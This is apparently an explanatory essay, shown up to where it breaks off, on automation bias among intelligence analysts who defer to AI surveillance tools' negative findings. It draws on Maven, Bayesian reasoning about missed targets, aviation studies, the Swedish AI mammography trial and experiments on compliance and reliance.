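# Automation Bias and Analysts' Deference to Negative Findings from AI Surveillance Tools

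## How analysts use AI detections and summaries

Automation bias is the habit of giving an automated tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to other available evidence. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s. Intelligence and security analysts now face a similar problem, because many of them start from what an AI tool has marked in an image or kept in a summary, and may never look at the original material. The tool can mislead them by reporting a threat that does not exist or by missing a real one.

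An imagery analyst might start a shift with 500 new satellite images of a border region to search for mobile missile launchers. An AI tool has already processed the images and drawn boxes on 30 of them. The analyst opens those 30 first and then has to decide what to do about the other 470. Reviewing them at one minute each would take seven hours and fifty minutes, the rest of the shift, and the tool is meant to save the analyst that work.

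Suppose that 20 of the 500 images show a launcher and that the tool marked 16 of those 20. The shift's images then divide as follows.

| | Launcher in the image | No launcher in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marks the image | 16 hits | 14 false alarms |
| Tool does not mark the image | 4 misses | 466 correct rejections |

If a target is present, the tool's output is a hit when it reports the target and a miss when it does not. If no target is present, the output is a false alarm when the tool reports one and a correct rejection when it reports nothing.

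The analyst never sees this table. By opening the 30 marked images, the analyst can separate hits from false alarms within minutes. On the screen, however, the 4 misses look just like the 466 correct rejections until someone opens the unmarked images or learns of the place from another source, such as an informant or a radio intercept. The analyst therefore learns about misses late or never.

### Two kinds of tool

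In the essay *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves, for example, so they delegate the sensing and sense-making to an intelligence service. AI tools extend this delegation, with computer vision taking over part of the sensing and language models part of the sense-making.

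Computer vision software learns from labelled examples to find objects in pictures and video. It typically scores each candidate object and displays those that pass a threshold. The user sees a box around a vehicle, or gets an alert when a person crosses a fence line. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, work on text. An analyst can give one a folder of reports and ask for a summary, or ask whether any report mentions a particular unit.

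Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, and it combines AI detections and summaries. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, its computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone feeds with yellow boxes, and its language-model tools let users query documents they have uploaded. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took charge of Maven's imagery work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that several military analytic workflows already use the computer vision.

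The main argument for such tools is the volume of imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. Without a tool, even one that misses some targets, often nobody would look at the imagery at all. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. However, the smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice something that the tool did not mark.

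CSIS stresses that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. But this review covers only labeled images. Whether anyone opens an unlabeled image depends on local habit and the time left in the shift.

### Where the tools are in use

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official. Mazol linked the growth to the war against Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). European countries are also buying similar tools. Poland's military has a contract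 with SATIM, a Polish company whose software automatically analyses satellite radar images, and *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Germany has turned to the same firm.

General-purpose chatbots have spread even further. ChatGPT and Grok have joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which is intended for 3 million soldiers and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work only (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By late September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures cover the whole workforce, and the number of analysts among the users is not public.

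Intelligence agencies disclose their intentions for AI more readily than numbers. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). CIA director John Ratcliffe has argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency has to move fast (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

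Much else remains secret. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study focused on the United Kingdom, Privacy International had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and official speeches. It concluded that agencies probably use AI to map relationships, track movement and identify targets, almost entirely out of public view. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon that same month to publish more about its recently renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor used to do.

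CSIS and Harper describe Maven's users, targets and speed, but neither gives the share of real targets that its computer vision fails to mark, or how often analysts open an image that has no box on it. These are the most important missing figures for studying deference. Without them, outsiders cannot work out how often people have been misled when an operational tool marked nothing, so most of the usable evidence comes from pilots, students in laboratories and radiologists doing comparable work.

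### Three ways of reporting nothing

A negative finding is any output that indicates, either explicitly or by the absence of a detection, that nothing of interest is present. Analysts see negative findings in three forms, each of which provides a different amount of information.

The most definite negative finding is an explicit statement such as "no activity detected", which can come from an alerting system or from a chatbot's answer to a question. It refers to a place and a period, so an analyst can at least ask which images the tool examined, when the satellite took them, and what the tool counts as activity. The wording can also sound more certain than the process behind it justifies. "No activity detected" describes only what the tool detected, but a hurried reader can easily take it to mean "no activity".

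An image may have no mark for several reasons, which can all look identical on the screen. The tool may have examined the picture and found nothing, or found a possible launcher whose score fell just short of the threshold. The object may belong to a type that the developers never included in the training examples, or a fault in the data feed may have kept the image from reaching the tool. The analyst can still open the picture.

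Omissions from a summary are harder to question. One of 40 field reports might note that a garrison has cancelled all leave, which is an indicator, an observable sign that an adversary may be preparing something. If the language model leaves this out, the summary still reads as fluent and complete. The model may have treated the detail as minor, or may never have retrieved that report. To check for omissions, an analyst has to go back to the 40 reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

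These forms can also be combined. In an interview that CSIS cites, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can absorb thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. If the computer vision missed a launcher, the launcher would also be missing from the language model's input. The analyst would then read a summary of the region that doesn't mention the launcher, and would be two steps removed from the image that shows it.

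### The basic terms

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This common definition fits surveillance tools poorly, because leaving an image unmarked is not a recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, explicitly include a tool's silence in their definition, and they also require that there be evidence contradicting the tool. For example, a video tool might label a mountain road clear while the analyst's file holds a fresh radio intercept in which a driver describes a convoy there. An analyst who reports the road clear without checking the file shows what they call weak automation bias. One who reads the intercept and still reports the road clear because of the tool shows the strong form.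 By this definition, an analyst with no intercept and no other reason for doubt would make the same mistake without being biased.

Whether an error counts as automation bias also depends on whether the analyst had time to check the output. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved each target after a few seconds. To the extent that those analysts had no time to verify anything, they class the resulting errors as wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. The same reasoning applies to the analyst with 470 unopened images. If managers allotted one hour to them when planning the shift, they effectively decided that most would stay unopened. That may be a bad decision, but training the analyst to be more sceptical will not change it.

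Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the tool reported nothing. For example, bombers move to a forward airfield, the tool raises no alert, and the analyst on duty misses them although they are visible in that morning's image. A commission error is accepting a wrong positive output or wrong advice. For example, the tool labels a row of fuel trucks as missile launchers, and the analyst passes the label on although pictures from the previous week show the same trucks at a fuel depot. Researchers make a related distinction between compliance, which means acting on a tool's alerts, and reliance, which means not searching or acting when it gives no alert.

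Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, whether or not an error follows. A guard who checks the raw camera feeds only a few times an hour after months of dependable alerts is complacent if the post requires continuous watching. If no one intrudes, the complacency does no harm and leaves no trace. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

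Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a tool's advice when following it would give better results. An analyst who once saw the tool label a herd of cattle as an infantry platoon may ignore its detections for weeks, even though it finds more vehicles than the analyst does. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2015 onwards in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, although it outperformed human judgment.

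None of these labels explains why a particular person missed a particular thing. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms like "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of the causes, and that the usual response, more training or a new procedure, addresses only some of those causes. "Omission error" is a safer term because it describes what happened without assuming anything about the analyst's state of mind.

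### Cockpit origins

The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from aviation psychology, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set it out in 1996. Mosier had already worked on a simulator study, published in 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Because the study examined bad advice, it left open whether people miss more events when an aid gives no alert than they would without the aid.

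Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in more detail an experiment with the same sample size and error rates. Eighty undergraduates each flew a desktop simulation for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. Their main task was to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events in a corner of the screen and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

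The aid handled 88 of the 100 events in a session correctly, gave no alert for six, and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted for the other six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (41%), while those without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. Participants followed the false directives an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages for the published paper.

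In the 1999 study, participants with the aid responded correctly to more events over the whole session (88.67 out of 100) than those without it (83.68). The paper's abstract states that the unaided group outperformed the aided group, which was clearly true on the events where the aid was silent. According to the means in Skitka's report, aided participants made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but about 2.3 fewer on the events where it was silent and 3.9 fewer on those where it was wrong. An aid can thus improve the average and still make people much worse at catching the events that it misses. This trade-off is awkward for an analyst, because one missed launcher may matter more than a long run of correctly counted trucks.

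On average, participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations are imprecise because the group had only about 40 people. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the session, so their answers may partly have been explanations for their own mistakes.

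The experiment is the clearest early evidence that an aid's failure to flag an event is enough by itself to lower detection, but analysts work under different conditions. The students saw an event about every 40 seconds, whereas real launchers can be absent for months. A gauge reading returned to normal after ten seconds if the students did not react, but a satellite image stays on file. The students also knew that their instruments were infallible, whereas an analyst who opens an unmarked image has to interpret shadows and camouflage. This last difference probably makes it harder for analysts to overrule a tool that has flagged nothing, and the permanence of the image makes it easier.

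Professional experience did not prevent pilots from making the same errors. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots in a flight simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

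## What a report of no activity is worth as evidence

Analysts are often right to leave an image unopened when the tool has not marked it. They show automation bias only when they trust the absence of a mark more than the tool's accuracy warrants, so establishing bias requires an estimate of how likely an unmarked image is to contain no target. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives that estimate from three numbers: prevalence, the share of images that contain a target; sensitivity, the share of targets that the tool reports; and specificity, the share of target-free images on which it reports nothing.

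### The chance of a target after silence

Every unmarked image is either a miss or a correct rejection. The chance that an unmarked image contains a target is therefore the number of misses divided by the number of all unmarked images. Written with the three numbers, this is

P(target | silence) = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × specificity]

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity processes 10,000 images, of which 100 show activity. It marks 90 of these and misses 10. Of the 9,900 images without activity, it wrongly marks 495 and leaves 9,405 unmarked. Of the 9,415 unmarked images, 10 show activity, so the chance that an unmarked image shows activity is about 1 in 942, down from 1 in 100 for any image before the tool ran.

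The tool is correct on 99.9% of the images it leaves unmarked, mostly because activity is rare. Only 1 image in 100 shows any, so a broken tool that never marked anything would be correct on 99%. The working tool lowers the chance that an unmarked image shows activity from 1 in 100 to 1 in 942.

The analyst's information from other sources matters just as much. If an intercepted radio call has already raised the chance of a convoy on a road to 50%, the same report of no activity from the same tool lowers it only to 9.5%. An analyst who skips that image as readily as the rest treats two risks as equal when one is about 90 times the other. This is a good reason to reserve the term automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues do, for cases in which other evidence contradicts the tool.

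### When a second look pays

Opening an unmarked image takes time, and the analyst may still overlook the target. Let p be the chance that a target is there, h the chance that the analyst finds it if it is, M the cost of a miss and C the cost of looking. If nobody opens the image, the expected loss is p × M. If the analyst opens it, the expected loss is C + p × (1 − h) × M. Looking is cheaper when

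p × h × M > C

Suppose an analyst takes one minute to check an image and finds 70% of the targets the tool missed. Checking all 9,415 unmarked images would then take 157 hours and find 7 of the 10 missed targets, or about 22 hours per target. It is worth spending that long to find a mobile missile launcher in a crisis, but not to find one more supply truck at a known depot.

This version of the rule leaves out the analyst's own false alarms. An analyst who wrongly reports a target in 1% of the empty images will produce about 94 false reports along with the 7 real finds, and the work of following up on them belongs on the C side.

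The rule's weak point is M, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a missed attack. If M is set high enough, the rule favours opening every image, which analysts don't have time to do on any shift. The rule is more useful for deciding what to open first. An analyst with one spare hour can spend it on images that scored just below the tool's threshold, places another source has mentioned, and places where a miss would do the most damage.

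### Absent evidence in intelligence tradecraft

Intelligence services worried about absent evidence long before they had AI tools. The standard text is Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to list every plausible hypothesis, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and ask what they should expect to see if each were true. Heuer gives four possible reasons why they might not see it: it has not happened, it is not normally observable, the adversary is concealing it, or nobody has looked for it.

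Heuer also suggests estimating the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities. In the example, the tool reports no activity on 95% of images without activity and on 10% of images with it, so a report of no activity separates the two hypotheses well. But the tool might also report no activity on 95% of images where the activity is expertly camouflaged. The report would then not help an analyst distinguish a well-hidden brigade from an empty valley.

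Heuer warns against rejecting the possibility of deception just because there is no sign of it, since good deception leaves few signs. Taken alone, that advice would let an analyst keep suspecting any threat indefinitely, but Heuer allows analysts to drop the hypothesis once a systematic search has found nothing. A tool's report of no activity meets that standard only if the tool could have detected the hidden activity.

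People are poor at noticing missing information. In the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. For some, the diagram left out three of its seven branches. These mechanics should have moved all the missing failures into "other problems", but they increased that category by only half the right amount. Non-mechanics did worse. Heuer expected intelligence analysts to find missing information even harder to spot because their problems are less orderly, though the experiment did not test any analysts. He suggests that analysts write down what information is missing, consider what it might have shown, and lower their confidence accordingly.

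A more recent CIA article, *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), objects that Heuer's focus on psychology neglects the logic of evidence, which does not depend on how brains work. The objection has some merit for negative findings, because an unbiased analyst can still misjudge a tool's report of no activity if the figures for the tool's accuracy are wrong.

### Accuracy outside the test

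Developers measure sensitivity on images whose contents they already know. Real operations bring different terrain, weather and vehicles, and developers may have little material to test on beforehand. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that data about war is limited, which may limit what AI systems can do in wartime.

Medical tools give an idea of how much accuracy can vary. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* reports that AI triage in one breast-screening workflow had a sensitivity of 72%, and cites a study of another system that reached 90%. Part of that gap may come from differences between the products rather than the settings. But a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 72% in the field would nearly triple the imagery tool's misses, from 10 targets to 28, and raise the chance of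 a target in an unmarked image to 1 in 337.

An agency could check how often unmarked images contain targets by opening a random sample of them, but targets are so rare that this would be slow. Even if reviewers never missed a target, they would have to open about 2,800 unmarked images and find none to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 942 contained one. At a minute per image, this would take about 47 hours, and the result would hold only until the terrain, the season or the adversary's habits changed.

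### Adversaries who conceal

Adversaries who learn that a tool is being used to monitor them have every reason to change their habits. If netting, decoys or night movement cut its sensitivity to 50%, it will miss 50 of the 100 targets. The analyst would then have 9,455 unmarked images, and about 1 in 189 would contain activity, five times the rate that the test results implied. The same 157 hours of review would now find 35 targets, one every four and a half hours. The screen would look almost the same, with more than 500 marks, only 40 fewer than before.

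The 50% is an assumption, but an overall figure can hide an even worse problem, because adversaries put the most effort into hiding what matters most. If 90 of the 100 targets are supply trucks, which the tool finds 95% of the time, and the other 10 are missile launchers, which it finds 45% of the time, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Yet it misses more than half of the launchers, and an analyst who applies the overall figure to them will expect it to miss one in ten.

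In a separate paper, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer concluded that the deceiver has a clear advantage, and that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. Months of reports of no activity in a valley could easily lead analysts to believe that it is unused. An adversary who wanted to use the valley would then only have to keep the tool from reporting activity for a little longer.

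### Places that the sensor never saw

A tool can also leave an image unmarked because it had no usable view. Suppose that thick cloud covers 3,000 of the 10,000 images and that the tool marks none of them. Each cloudy image still has the same 1 in 100 chance of showing a place with activity as before the tool ran. If the screen does not distinguish cloudy images from clear ones, the analyst sees about 9,590 unmarked images, and 37 of them, or 1 in 259, contain missed targets.

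A shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville shows how gun detection software can miss a gun. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old schoolmate and then killed himself. The school district had bought Omnilert, software that watches security cameras for visible guns and sends possible detections to a person for confirmation. The software raised no alert for the shooter's gun. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that district officials told CNN the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them.

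In a fuller account later printed in WPLN News's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera raised an alert afterwards, when police officers drew their guns. That is fair evidence that the software was running, but not that it would have recognised a handgun across a crowded cafeteria.

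Both organisations had reason to defend themselves. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that a wounded student sued Omnilert and another company on May 1, 2026. Omnilert had not yet answered in court when WPLN News covered the case. But the two organisations' accounts agree that the software never had a usable view of the gun. Anyone who took the lack of an alert to mean that the whole building was clear would have been relying on about a quarter of its cameras.

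If the company is right about where the camera was pointing, a guard who checked that camera's picture would have seen no gun either, so h in the second-look rule was zero and only a different view could have helped. The district has since put the software on more cameras and added a separate system of weapon scanners. Neither news report describes a guard who ignored other warnings because the software gave no alert, so Antioch is a case of poor coverage, not automation bias.

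### Errors that people and tools share

A second look helps most when analysts can see what the tool cannot. The 70% in the example is the analyst's chance of finding targets that the tool missed. It may be well below the analyst's usual success rate, because some targets, such as a launcher in deep shadow under netting, are hard for both software and people to spot. People also find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.

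Breast screening gives a rough measure of how much human and software errors overlap. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published the first results of a large Swedish trial of AI in mammography in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). They cite earlier studies in which the same software gave its top risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds after radiologists had found nothing. If human and software errors were independent, the two shares would be about equal.

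Many interval cancers are not yet visible at the earlier screening, which explains part of the gap. In retrospective reviews, only about 20–30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Still, the software ranked a large share, 45%, as high-risk after radiologists had passed them. Radiologists and the software miss some of the same cancers, but each also catches many that the other misses.

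Repeated reports of no activity raise the same problem. If the tool's errors were independent from one day to the next, finding nothing in two images of the same place would lower the chance of a target from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,900. But if the same netting covers the same launcher on both days, the second image adds almost no evidence that the target is absent.

### The case for deference

None of these doubts makes it unreasonable to defer to a tool that reports no activity. Cooper (2024), a US Army intelligence officer, notes in *AI and Intelligence Analysis* that people still do not analyse everything agencies collect. Rechecking unmarked images leaves analysts less time for that unanalysed material.

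The best evidence that deference can work comes from the Swedish trial, whose main results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after first reading the scan without them.

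*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692).

Interval cancers are the best test of deference, because they include the cancers that screening overlooked. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end was just below the 20% increase that the researchers had agreed in advance to accept. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

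Lång and colleagues' breakdown of roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group shows why it made sense to ration the second reading.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on low-score scans to find one cancer. A second radiologist would need even longer, because only the cancers the first had missed would be left to find. The second-look rule favours moving that time to the scans with a score of 10, as the trial did.

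The researchers also expected and wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-score scans if they knew cancer was very unlikely, and would overlook less if they knew a scan was high-risk. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It would count as automation bias only if the radiologists trusted the scores too much.

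The trial supports using low scores only in place of a second reading, because a radiologist still read every scan. For the analyst with 470 unopened images, the tool's report of no activity replaces the only reading. Trust in low scores also cannot account for the extra cancers found, since 85% of the cancers in the breakdown came from scans with a score of 10, where radiologists had marks to help them and a colleague to check their work. For low scores, the trial shows that having one reader instead of two on about 92% of scans did not lead to a clear rise in interval cancers.

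Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the bolder step of having no person read the lowest-risk scans. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that a cautious threshold cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the scans with cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports higher detection with AI in routine programmes. In Denmark, it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These programmes did not assign women at random, so they are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, but they make it less likely that the Swedish result was a local fluke.

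### How watching an adversary differs from cancer screening

The Swedish software may have had a blind spot for invasive lobular cancers, which are often subtle. Radiologists found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the control group, although that difference could be chance. If the blind spot is real, it will be about the same size next year, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to the software. An adversary who discovered a similar weakness in a surveillance tool would move as much activity as possible into it.

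Coverage was also far better. Every woman had a standard set of views of each breast. The hospital knew when the software had failed to score a scan, and those 368 scans went through ordinary double reading. A surveillance tool may give no warning when an image fails to reach it.

Screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they miss within about two years, when women develop symptoms and their diagnoses enter the cancer registry. The Swedish researchers could therefore measure sensitivity and would have noticed a large drop. Imagery analysts have no such registry, so they may not know whether their tool's sensitivity is 90% or 50%.

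Even in the hospital, Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the software too much over time. Enrolment lasted 20 months, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in the field. The trial therefore cannot show how carefully radiologists will read low-score scans after ten years of finding cancer in almost none of those scans.

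## Trust in alerts, trust in silence, and how each is measured

An analyst can trust a tool's marks without trusting its silence, or the reverse. One analyst might open every marked image within seconds and still work through the unmarked ones. Another might stop taking the marks seriously after weeks of false alarms but still leave the unmarked images closed. Surveying both analysts on how much they trust the tool would not reveal this difference.

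### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance (acting on alerts) from reliance (not acting when there are none). The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* prefers these terms to others such as complacency because an observer can record both behaviours without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

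A person who uses a tool well bases compliance on the share of alerts that are true and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. In the earlier shift of 500 images, those shares were 53% and 99%.

False alarms should erode compliance, the tendency to act on alerts, because they make alerts less informative. Misses should erode reliance, the tendency to trust the tool's silence, for the same reason. If neither error affected the other tendency, an agency could lower its tool's detection threshold, accept more false alarms, and expect analysts to treat unmarked images much as before.

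### Tests with simulated drones and gauges

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the prediction in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. The participants flew a simulated drone along a route, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. An automated aid was meant to sound an alert when a system failed. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks, which would be expected if participants kept returning to the gauges. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

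Eye movements are a more direct measure. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked during a similar task with ten system failures. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that made three false alarms and one miss, and one had an aid that made three misses and one false alarm.

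| Aid | Looking time on the gauges, quiet periods | Delay before first look at the gauges, busy periods | Failures caught, busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s after the failure | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s after the alert | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s after the alert | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s after the alert | 58% |

The main differences fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots whose aid missed failures watched the gauges more, and still looked at them immediately when an alert sounded. Pilots whose aid raised false alarms were slow to look after an alert, then checked for about seven more seconds before responding. But they also looked at the gauges about twice as much in quiet periods as pilots with the perfect aid, although their aid missed only one failure. With about ten pilots in each group and only a few errors per aid, this could have been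 noise.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, published in *Human Factors* in 2007. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they monitored a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each, the gauge left its safe range 40 times. One group again had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid signaled all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid signaled only eight failures and gave no false alarms. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was right.

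Misses did not reduce compliance. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, even when the alert was true.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance with the joystick task, because anyone who glances at the gauge lets the ball drift. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. But during silence they tracked the ball clearly worse than participants with the perfect aid. They also tracked it worse than the miss-prone group, though that difference could be due to chance. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

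### The dispute over independence

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for this spillover. Frequent alert sounds may distract people. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower a person's opinion of the whole aid. Or people may watch the gauge to judge the next alert faster, although the false-alarm group's slow responses lend this little support. The researchers also concede that their data do not rule out a single underlying form of trust.

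Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, found the same asymmetry between false alarms and misses in a target detection task. The asymmetry shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages, which favours the explanation that people notice false alarms more. But Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, found no general asymmetry when participants screened simulated baggage. Participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms did more damage overall.

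The stakes may account for some of the disagreement. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016), 72 students searched blurry images of nine digits for a 3. The image vanished after one second, and students could then give up two points for a second look lasting three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, the cancer group often took second looks, after both "target" and "no target" indications. The tissue group took far fewer and showed no spillover.

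In both groups, students whose aid was right 80% of the time, whether or not it reported a target, still bought more second looks after "no target". Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that people are especially unwilling to miss something, so almost any doubt about an aid makes them check its negative findings. Intelligence work is closer to the cancer story than to the tissue story. If these results carry over, an analyst who fears missing an attack and sees many false alarms will probably check more unmarked images, at least when there is time.

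False alarms do not always reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people obeyed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In another simulator study it cites, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

Most participants in these studies were students, and those in the gauge experiment learned within 30 seconds when the aid had missed something. Analysts learn of their tool's misses late or never, so their reliance on it may depend mostly on how many false alarms they see. If a developer raises the tool's threshold because analysts complain about false alarms, the tool will miss more targets. Analysts will see only that more of its marks are correct, and they may become more willing to leave unmarked images unopened. Nobody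 appears to have tested this on working analysts, but the possibility is a practical reason to care whether the spillover is real.

### Measures of behaviour

Researchers have several ways to measure these habits, and each can make the same person look more or less trusting.

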